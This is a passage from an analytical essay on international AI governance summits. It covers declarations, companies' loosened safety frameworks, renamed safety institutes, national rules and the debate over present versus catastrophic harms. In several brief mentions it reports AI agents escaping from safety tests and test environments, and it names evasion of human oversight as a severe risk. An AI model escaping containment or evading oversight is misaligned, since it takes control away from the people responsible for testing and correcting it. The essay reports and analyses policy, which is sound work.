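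This is one observer's judgement, and a government official from a country that Bletchley did not invite might reasonably disagree. But it does expose a weakness in the claim that a bigger summit is more democratic. A student in a crowd of 300,000 can listen to a chief executive but has less chance to interrupt one than a critic at a table of 20. New Delhi gave more governments a part in the process, but there is little sign that it gave ordinary people or their organisations more influence than they had at Bletchley.

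### A text that cost little to sign

The obvious explanation for the long list of signatories is that the declaration required nothing of them. Governments have signed more demanding texts in much smaller numbers:

| Text | What endorsers accepted | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation, with no specific duty | 90 countries and two organisations |
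| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, February 2026 | A voluntary framework for wider access to basic AI resources | 25 countries and organisations |
| Agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Founding membership of a new international body | 29 countries |
| Statement on frontier AI, September 2026 | A call for mandatory testing before release | 21 countries and the European Commission |
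| AI supply-chain declaration, November 2026 | Joint protection of supplies for AI | 10 countries |

Part of this pattern comes from rivalry between countries rather than from what the agreements require of them. The July agreement created a Shanghai-based body whose founders included China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to the Nepali news site Ekantipur (2026). Some American allies would avoid it whatever its terms. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes the November text as the work of Pax Silica, a partnership formed amid competition with China, so its members would not have expected China to sign.

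The charter is the fairest comparison with the declaration, because it came from the same summit and was also voluntary. It attracted just over a quarter as many endorsers. The charter is more specific about what countries should share, and that alone may have put governments off. Some may have had too little time to study it. Fear of legal duties can't explain the difference, since neither document creates any.

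*What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) compares the declaration with trade policy. Recent agreements between the United States and India, the United States and Indonesia, and the EU and the South American bloc Mercosur require the parties to change their laws so that data and digital services can cross borders freely, and they tighten protection for trade secrets. The United States, India, Indonesia and the EU also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. They were evidently willing to accept binding duties on technology for the sake of commerce, so the declaration's lack of such duties reflects a choice about what deserved a binding promise.

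Governments can be sincere when they sign a declaration that creates no legal duties, and the Bletchley declaration created none either. But a summit can gain legitimacy from its results only if it produces some, such as a safer product or a better law. Until that happens, the declaration's long list of endorsers shows only broad participation.

### The value of members before a crisis

Defenders can reply that the summits should gather members while it is easy. An expert on international governance made a version of this argument to Transformer. He said that if "something bad happens in the world" around 2029 and every government agrees to meet, they would be grateful that a series of summits already existed.

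His argument supports keeping the summits going, but it doesn't justify a broad agenda or 90 signatories, since a small group of countries that met only on frontier risk could also call an emergency meeting. The case for wide membership depends on the UN advisers' point that incidents cross borders. If a pathogen made with an AI model's help first appeared in Mozambique, health officials elsewhere would want the Mozambican government to already know the people running the safety institutes. Such a government is more likely to attend a summit for access to AI and better health services than for frontier risk.

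This is a good argument for having Mozambique attend, but a weaker one for the declaration, which does not give its signatories a contact point or a procedure for sharing warnings. Both would also need to be in place before the crisis.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that wide membership matters much even then. He told Perrigo that because frontier AI comes almost entirely from the United States and "a little bit" from China, other countries have no leverage to force a global conversation. Transformer draws a similar conclusion and prefers a smaller core group for the most dangerous systems. Leicht is right about who has the power to stop a dangerous model. But people elsewhere would still bear some of the damage, which gives them a claim to be heard, so a forum without them might be effective and still lack input legitimacy.

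The September 2026 statement on frontier AI, issued after AI systems escaped from safety tests, partly tested the defenders' hope. The statement did not come out of a summit, and a worse incident might have persuaded more governments to sign. Still, the United States, China and India had all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February, and none of them signed the September statement.

### Evidence that would show a real gain

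National policies are the most promising place to look for results. A citation of the summit's Guidance Note in a later law or strategy would prove little by itself, because officials often cite international documents for show. It would be much more convincing if, for example, Tanzania published a draft policy that did not require testing public chatbots in Swahili, then added that requirement to the final version and credited the note. Researchers would also have to check that officials had not taken the idea from the OECD's older principles.

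The Trusted AI Commons could provide even plainer evidence. If a ministry used one of its tests to reject a faulty product, or to make the seller fix it before the purchase, the summit would have protected somebody. The Commons had not opened as of June 2026, so it is too early to call it a failure.

The Geneva summit will show whether the newcomers of 2026 return and whether more African governments sign, which they may do if the text offers them something. The Swiss hosts could publish the governments' proposed changes, as well as a draft in time for outsiders to comment. Readers could then see whether wording proposed by Bhutan or Bolivia stayed in the text despite a US objection, which would be better evidence of small countries' standing than another 90 signatures.

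## Whether commitments on extreme risks weakened, and why

New Delhi brought more governments into the summits, but some people who work on extreme risks think this weakened the work that began at Bletchley. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect called the danger "dilution" and suggested that the organisers push one theme, or perhaps two. Transformer argued that the summits had lost their focus and their potential for meaningful progress, and did not expect New Delhi to produce anything like the promises companies had made in Seoul. After the summit, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had discussed the risks privately "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome left them out.

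Brakel is right about the declaration. His remark also counts against part of the dilution claim, because delegates who felt more urgency than ever had not forgotten extreme risks amid the seven themes. It matters more whether governments and companies did less about those risks, and the best way to find out is to check what became of each promise made at Bletchley and Seoul.

### The thresholds that governments promised

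The ministers in Seoul had hoped to use the Paris summit to discuss proposals for shared thresholds of severe risk. A month before Paris, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, listed continued progress on the safety commitments as one of three conditions for success. But nearly a year after the summit, there was still no authoritative, generally accepted set of thresholds, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). The governments did not return to setting thresholds in the New Delhi Declaration.

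This promise has fared worst of all those made in Seoul. Without shared thresholds, each company decides what counts as too dangerous. The developer of Heron, an invented model, treated a 25 percent success rate among novices as its warning line. A rival could choose 50 percent and release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, and governments would have no agreed figure to hold it to.

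Part of the difficulty is scientific. Anthropic (2026) reported that the capability levels it had set for itself were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

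Governments with a narrower agenda would have faced the same problem. They could still have published provisional thresholds and revised them, as several companies did.

### How well companies kept their promises

Twelve companies have published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues name six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight, including all three Chinese signatories. Both sources agree on the twelve that have published, but Stelling and colleagues count fewer that have not because they leave two signatories off both lists.

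Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies, giving firm promises more credit than statements that a company "may" do something. Two researchers split the first assessment, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent on explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. The companies' measures for reducing risk scored lowest on loss of control, with a median of 6 percent. Most companies still offer research plans instead of safeguards against that danger, although ministers in Seoul had named evasion of human oversight as a severe risk. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

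The scoring is harsh, since its criteria come from industries with decades of practice. SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. Companies do not always follow their frameworks, either. The researchers point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results.

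The closest comparison for evidence about conduct is an earlier set of promises that companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They then searched for public evidence that each of 16 companies had satisfied each indicator by the end of 2024.

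The average score was 54 percent, with companies ranging from 13 percent (Apple) to 83 percent (OpenAI). On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of these barely develop their own models, and others may protect their weights well without publishing the details. Even so, the study shows that companies left large gaps in their public record of compliance while safety was still the summits' leading theme.

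### Two frameworks that became looser

A promise that scores low may have been weak from the beginning, so a low score alone does not show that it weakened. Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, so the researchers could compare the earlier and later versions directly.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside specialists test its safeguards. In the final version, published in August, it wrote only that it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases with a statement that it "may notify" them, and it removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

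Google DeepMind made its thresholds vaguer. Its threshold for models that speed up AI research had included the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace, but the next version referred only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates". The company also allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it would add little to the risk competitors' models already posed.

Neither company explained its changes clearly, so outsiders can't tell whether they had learned that the earlier promises were badly designed or had simply found them inconvenient. Stelling and her co-authors acknowledge that a company might simplify its public document while improving its private practice. The xAI case is more troubling because the company dropped thresholds that one of its models had already passed.

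### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the company with the highest score, made the biggest retreat. On 24 February 2026, three days after India announced the endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that the new version dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

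Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will adopt whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes its existing protections against models helping with chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation. In place of the pause, the company promised to report on its models' overall risk every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding.

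The old promise had an exception in a footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent measures. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever stop, and after some hesitation they decided that it was better for the company to be open about this than to make a promise it would not keep.

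They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny, perhaps from regulators. If Anthropic instead reports a high risk and defends releasing the model anyway, that is unlikely to cause the same alarm.

The new policy also fits badly with Anthropic's promise in Seoul to hold back any model that it could not keep within its thresholds. Anthropic can now report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and carry on. By the end of May it had revised the policy three more times, according to its list of versions. Although it published marked-up copies showing each of those revisions, which is better practice than xAI's or Google DeepMind's, little besides its reputation keeps it from changing its limits again.

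### Institutes that lost the word "safety"

The AI safety institutes were renamed but kept much of their work. When the British body became the AI Security Institute, it said that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that it had pledged to study bias and misinformation in 2023. The renamed institute therefore did less work on everyday harms and became more specialised in extreme risks.

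The American change went further. The renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation also took on the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Other countries had regarded the body as a partner in testing, and it now also had to defend American companies against those countries' rules.

The institutes' international network changed more slowly. Nine countries and the EU founded it in November 2024 to build on a statement from Seoul, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its purpose as a new phase of cooperation on AI safety. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. In it, British officials called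 public trust "vital to AI adoption", already using the language of the New Delhi summit two months before it took place.

All ten members of the network remained, including the United States. In 2026 they met again in Seoul and finished their first guide to good practice for independent testers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out the most that a model can do. The last of these matters for extreme risks because a careless tester may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability when it only needed better instructions. The network next plans to study agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

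This work is useful, and the network has continued it through a change of American government. But nobody has taken over the job of setting the shared thresholds, which were meant to define when a developer should stop, something good measurement doesn't do.

### The scientific report

The promise of a shared scientific account of the dangers has held up best. Yoshua Bengio's team published the second full edition of its report, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report has kept its original subject, and its panel extends beyond the G7 to countries including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Kenya.

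The United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to back the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its absence does not alter the evidence, but it makes the findings easier for American officials to ignore. In any case, the panel gives only technical feedback, and the report does not endorse any particular policy.

### What came before New Delhi

New Delhi can't have caused most of these changes, because they happened first.

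| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act |
| November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the American presidential election |
| February 2025 | The Paris summit takes place without agreed risk thresholds; eight companies miss the deadline for frameworks; Britain renames its institute |
| June 2025 | The United States renames its institute; G7 leaders issue an AI statement that does not contain the word "safety" |
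| August 2025 | xAI publishes its looser framework |
| December 2025 | The institutes' network drops "safety" from its name |
| Early February 2026 | The second scientific report appears without American backing |
| 16–21 February 2026 | The New Delhi summit |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause |

Only Anthropic's decision came after the New Delhi summit, and the three days between them were very little time to rewrite a long policy. The company did not mention the summit when it explained the change. The governments at New Delhi therefore contributed to the weakening mostly by not reviving the lapsed promises, which they could have done.

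This does not refute the dilution claim, because the agenda had widened before New Delhi. According to Transformer, Emmanuel Macron abandoned the safety focus in Paris, and New Delhi looked likely to be slightly better because safety would at least have its own working group. Anda Bologa of CEPA sees a gradual shift that began in Seoul, where governments started discussing how countries use AI across the economy. The claim should therefore be tested against the Paris summit, where the thresholds were due.

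### American policy, commerce and the agenda

The change of American government explains several of these events well. Kraus notes that the Biden administration had led much of the earlier cooperation, and that the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers drew heavily on promises companies had made to that administration. President Trump's officials distrusted international rules and suspected that "AI safety" was often a cover for left-wing social policy. These views explain the new American institute and probably the lack of American support for the scientific report.

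Trump's election cannot explain France's change of direction, because France began planning a different kind of summit before it. Commercial interests explain the change better. France first proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million and become a national hope in AI. One of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". The British case is also hard to blame on Washington alone. A government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of frontier models but had not done so a year later, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*.

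Competition between companies is the best explanation for the looser frameworks, and two companies have put it in writing. Google DeepMind now measures some risks against those its competitors pose. Anthropic argued that it would fall behind less careful developers if it stopped alone, and an executive told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If each company ties its limits to the others', any company that loosens its own gives the rest a reason to follow.

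The summits were probably responding to the same pressures as other forums, which also moved away from their earlier focus on AI's risks. If the summits' wider agenda had been the main cause, these forums should have kept that focus. The G7 did not admit dozens of developing countries or set up seven working groups, but its leaders moved from testing for biological threats in 2023 to prosperity and adoption in 2025. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, companies pledged to limit AI's risks to elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and Kraus found no attempt to replace it in 2025.

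The agenda still made some difference in Paris. The Seoul ministers had planned to bring proposals for thresholds to that meeting, and the French hosts were best placed to hold them to it. Instead, the hosts filled the main programme with investment and public benefits, which made it easy for everyone to let the deadline pass. The dilution claim is plausible for this promise, though it is hard to say how much a more focused summit would have achieved. Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, so the best achievable result was probably a set of thresholds without American support. That would still have given European regulators and the public something to compare with the companies' own limits.

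Anthropic's explanation gives this argument some further support. The company had hoped that by the time its models reached the most dangerous levels, governments would coordinate the safeguards that no single company could provide. It cited a RAND report that found the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. When Anthropic gave up on pausing, it blamed the slow pace of government action and "an anti-regulatory political climate". Its complaint was mainly about American federal policy, but the summits were one of the few places where governments might have organised such help, and by 2026 governments had stopped trying to do so there.

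### Rules made outside the summits

Some of the work begun at Bletchley and Seoul continued in national and European law. California and the EU have rules on safety frameworks, and Anthropic points to New York's RAISE Act, which also requires frontier developers to publish a framework. The laws have gaps too. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would violate California's rules.

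European officials gained the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). In December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to act during testing, when a new model is least understood.

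The United States moved in the same direction, but in a less orderly way. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

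Companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

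The accord calls for more than some of these companies had offered in their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind and Meta scores of only 10 percent each on external audits. How much the auditors can achieve will depend on what they may inspect and whether they can publish their findings.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic version of the Seoul commitments, with similar language on testing for severe threats (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). A research institute under China's industry ministry organised the commitments, which may give them more force than an ordinary industry pledge. But they did not require companies to set red lines, which was the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments.

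### What a wider summit changed

The broader summits had little effect on the European and American measures, and a weak international text evidently did not stop governments from acting firmly at home. The EU wrote the Commission's powers into law in 2024, before the Paris and New Delhi summits. In February 2026 the United States endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "risk", and four months later it was forcing a company to withdraw its models.

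These measures replace only part of what the summits began. The Seoul frameworks are public, so anyone can compare them, but by November the American administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangement (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). National powers also protect people unevenly. If Heron's developer sold the model worldwide, American officials might examine it before release and the Commission could demand changes. A Kenyan regulator would have to rely on their judgement without necessarily seeing their evidence, even though Kenya signed the Seoul ministers' statement and belongs to the testing network.

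The New Delhi summit did the most harm by failing to follow up on earlier commitments. The Asia Group's list of companies that signed the new pledges includes seven Seoul signatories, all of which had published safety frameworks. The hosts could have asked them to report on how they had applied their thresholds, but instead asked for usage data and multilingual tests. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, gave a keynote speech about every organisation's need to control its own AI, according to Nolan. Mistral had promised a safety framework by February 2025 and had not published one. The organisers could have asked him for it without dropping any of their themes.

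## Whether concern about one kind of harm crowds out the other

Many people think that attention to one kind of harm comes at the expense of the other, though asking Mistral for its framework would have taken the New Delhi organisers a few minutes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. As late as September 2025, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argued in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that the debate should turn away from superintelligence and the far future, though they said they took long-term risks seriously.

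The fear of dilution in New Delhi was the same complaint in reverse. Both sides assume that attention is a fixed sum. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) reports that the computer scientist Mark Riedl stated this assumption openly in 2023 when he said that research money and attention are limited. But working time is limited in a way that worry isn't. An official can start to worry about pandemics without ceasing to worry about fraud, but can't spend the same hours working on both.

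In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke into steps the argument that talk of AI catastrophe detracts from work on present harms. Critics say such talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for dangers that do not exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each of these things happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

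They found little evidence that the talk was the cause. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Politicians also continued to address present harms. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. California has since legislated on catastrophic risk too, by requiring safety frameworks.

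This evidence consists mostly of examples, and co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. The paper also concedes that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. It defends Bletchley by arguing that climate summits also concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others. That may be a good reason for a narrow agenda, but in making this argument the paper accepts that everyday harms got less attention at the summit.

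### Experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. The experiments included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

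They assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, the danger that AI might end humanity or permanently wreck civilisation. Another read about everyday harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across topics.

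Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The existential headlines did raise concern about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, readers rated AI's capability to cause one 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first study, and 0.25 points higher in the third. If these headlines were a distraction, ratings of everyday harms should have fallen. They mostly rose slightly:

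| Rating of everyday harms | Change in the first or second study | Change in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if none were true, so they also applied a stricter standard. Among the changes in the table, only the rise of 0.18 met it. The fall of 0.42 missed very narrowly, but it did not recur in the larger third study. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect there between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so any distraction was probably small.

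Participants thought AI was more capable of causing everyday harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. They were probably not comparing the sizes of the harms, since that would put a disaster threatening humanity on a par with biased decisions or lost jobs. The ratings are therefore a better guide to how worried people feel than to which danger they would tackle first.

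### What the experiments leave open

Participants using a rating scale don't have to choose between the two kinds of harm. They can rate both nine out of ten, whereas a minister with one free afternoon has to decide which to spend it on. The first two studies also asked participants for a ranking, which does force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of distraction on the ratings.

The participants were members of the public in two rich countries who answered online surveys after reading a handful of headlines. Years of news coverage might affect them differently. They also answered in the first half of 2024, long before AI agents escaped from safety tests, and may be more worried about catastrophe now.

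Hoes and Gilardi set out to test only one of the two complaints. A chart in their article shows how people who read about everyday harms rated existential risks, but they discussed only the effects of the existential headlines. They drew no conclusion about whether reading about bias makes people worry less about catastrophe, which is closer to what New Delhi's critics feared.

The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the experiments when it cites them as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a later review, also treats the result as evidence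 about individuals and leaves open the effect on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It discusses the experiments alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, because voters may stay worried about a problem after it has dropped off their government's agenda.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages about AI, report that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, publicity about everyday harms might help campaigners on extreme risks rather than crowd out their concerns, since people who already worry about AI may be readier to listen. But people who worry about AI in general do not necessarily support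 testing whether models could help with weapons, and several of the researchers work for campaigning or communications organisations.

### How far apart the researchers are

Governments take much of their advice from researchers, who have formed two partly separate communities. One studies loss of control and similar dangers, usually under the name AI safety, and the other studies bias, lack of accountability and other present harms, usually under the name AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two communities are by looking at who writes papers together.

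Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used 216 keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They counted a paper as pure if all its keywords came from one field's list, and as mixed if the keywords came from both lists. Only 9.5 percent were mixed. They then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers.

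Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, compared with about half if specialists had paired up at random. But this figure seems to leave out the 51 percent of authors whose papers contained keywords from both lists. The separate figures for each community are 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. Those imply about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every tie between the two, so 4.9 of every 5.9 ties, or 83 percent, are within one community. This calculation matches the reported figure only if authors with keywords from both lists are excluded.

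So the specialists are far apart, but a large group works between them. It is hard to say how large this group is, because even someone with ten papers on safety and a single keyword from the ethics list would count as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two communities. The best-connected 1 percent of authors appear on 58.0 percent of the shortest co-author chains between a safety specialist and an ethics specialist. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this pattern comes from the way research networks are ordinarily structured. Their better evidence is that only 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent under shuffled labels.

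A gap between two communities does not show that one is crowding out the other. They may write few papers together because they use different methods, and both may be growing. To detect crowding out, someone would have to examine a fixed budget, such as that of a grant programme, and check whether awards for one field fell as awards for the other rose.

"Safety" covers more research than this division suggests. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer reviewed, that gave the need for safe AI as part of their motivation. The papers came from searches of two databases up to 1 November 2023 and from following citations from 11 influential papers. The review sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with reliability problems caused by noisy data and unusual inputs. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few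 papers that discussed existential risk directly.

The method favoured this result. "Robust" was one of three safety-related search terms, so papers on noisy data were bound to appear. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mostly left out preprints and online forums, where much of the work on extreme risks first appears, and they stopped searching on the day the Bletchley summit opened. The review therefore can't show how much effort goes into each kind of risk today, but it shows that engineers had long treated reliability as part of safety, so the Indian organisers had precedent for doing the same.

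### Ranking both kinds of risk together

Several scholars think it is a mistake to set the two concerns against each other. Sætra and Danaher recommend the ordinary methods of risk management, in which an organisation places every danger on a grid by its likelihood and impact. It might rate runaway AI as unlikely but enormously harmful, and biased decisions as nearly certain but less harmful. For each risk, the organisation then chooses whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

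They compare this with a chemical company that has to prevent spills now and also prepare for the possibility that its carbon-heavy business may not survive. Sensible executives would plan for both, but a company has a board that controls the budget and can settle disagreements. The governments at a summit have no such body. The grid can show that both risks deserve work, but not how to divide 20 staff between them.

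The grid also requires estimates that nobody has. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that a proper analysis might put the risks in very different places. Some critics would refuse to take part. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, because she regards their warnings as a distraction tactic. Sætra and Danaher accept that such critics are unlikely to agree on a grid.

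The method would still improve on the New Delhi summit, whose declaration identified no risks, because a government would have to identify a risk before tolerating it.

### Agreeing on the policy and not the reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that the two sides could cooperate without settling their argument. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree about principles still agree on what to do. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example.

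Stix and Maas use disinformation as one example of an AI issue on which people with different concerns could support the same law. Some want to protect voters from fakes at the next election, while others want a society that can still think clearly if a far more powerful technology arrives. Stix and Maas suggest similar agreements on military AI and on publishing research that others might misuse.

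They also warn that officials may treat quarrelling experts as just more interest groups. In their account, a public feud weakened nanotechnology researchers' political influence in the early 2000s, while scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. These few historical cases make the advice plausible, but they can't prove that unity works.

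People who avoid discussing their reasons risk agreeing on something empty. Stix and Maas foresaw this "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", in which vague principles hide the disagreement and produce no policy. The New Delhi Declaration came close to it, since the United States and the EU could both endorse the text while reading it differently.

One proposed remedy is to agree only on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests. This is good advice when both sides want the same measure. It can't help a government that can afford only one project when one side wants a laboratory for biological risks and the other wants better medical advice in Hausa.

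### Catastrophe through smaller harms

Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the review of safety research, goes further and argues that everyday harms could themselves lead to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly overwhelms humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock that a healthy society could have survived causes permanent collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that harms from existing AI could make other existential dangers worse.

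Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and badly secured household devices have given criminals a way into other systems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

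Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but argues that today's world is much more closely connected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. These connections make a global crisis more likely, but they do not show that people could never rebuild. She also accepts that the interactions are hard to predict and wants better monitoring and computer simulations. For now, the scenario shows that such a path is conceivable, but its probability is unknown.

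The attack that starts the collapse is also an extreme risk in the ordinary sense, so someone who puts extreme risks first could read the story as a reason to prevent large cyberattacks. Kasirzadeh would answer that another shock will come eventually, and that only a resilient society will survive it. Both points are sound, so her argument gives people worried about catastrophe a reason to care about disinformation and mass unemployment. It gives them much less reason to care about tenant screening or a faulty benefits system, which can ruin lives without threatening civilisation.

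Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulating harms need many bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find. A government persuaded by her would have to pay for both, so the two would still compete for resources.

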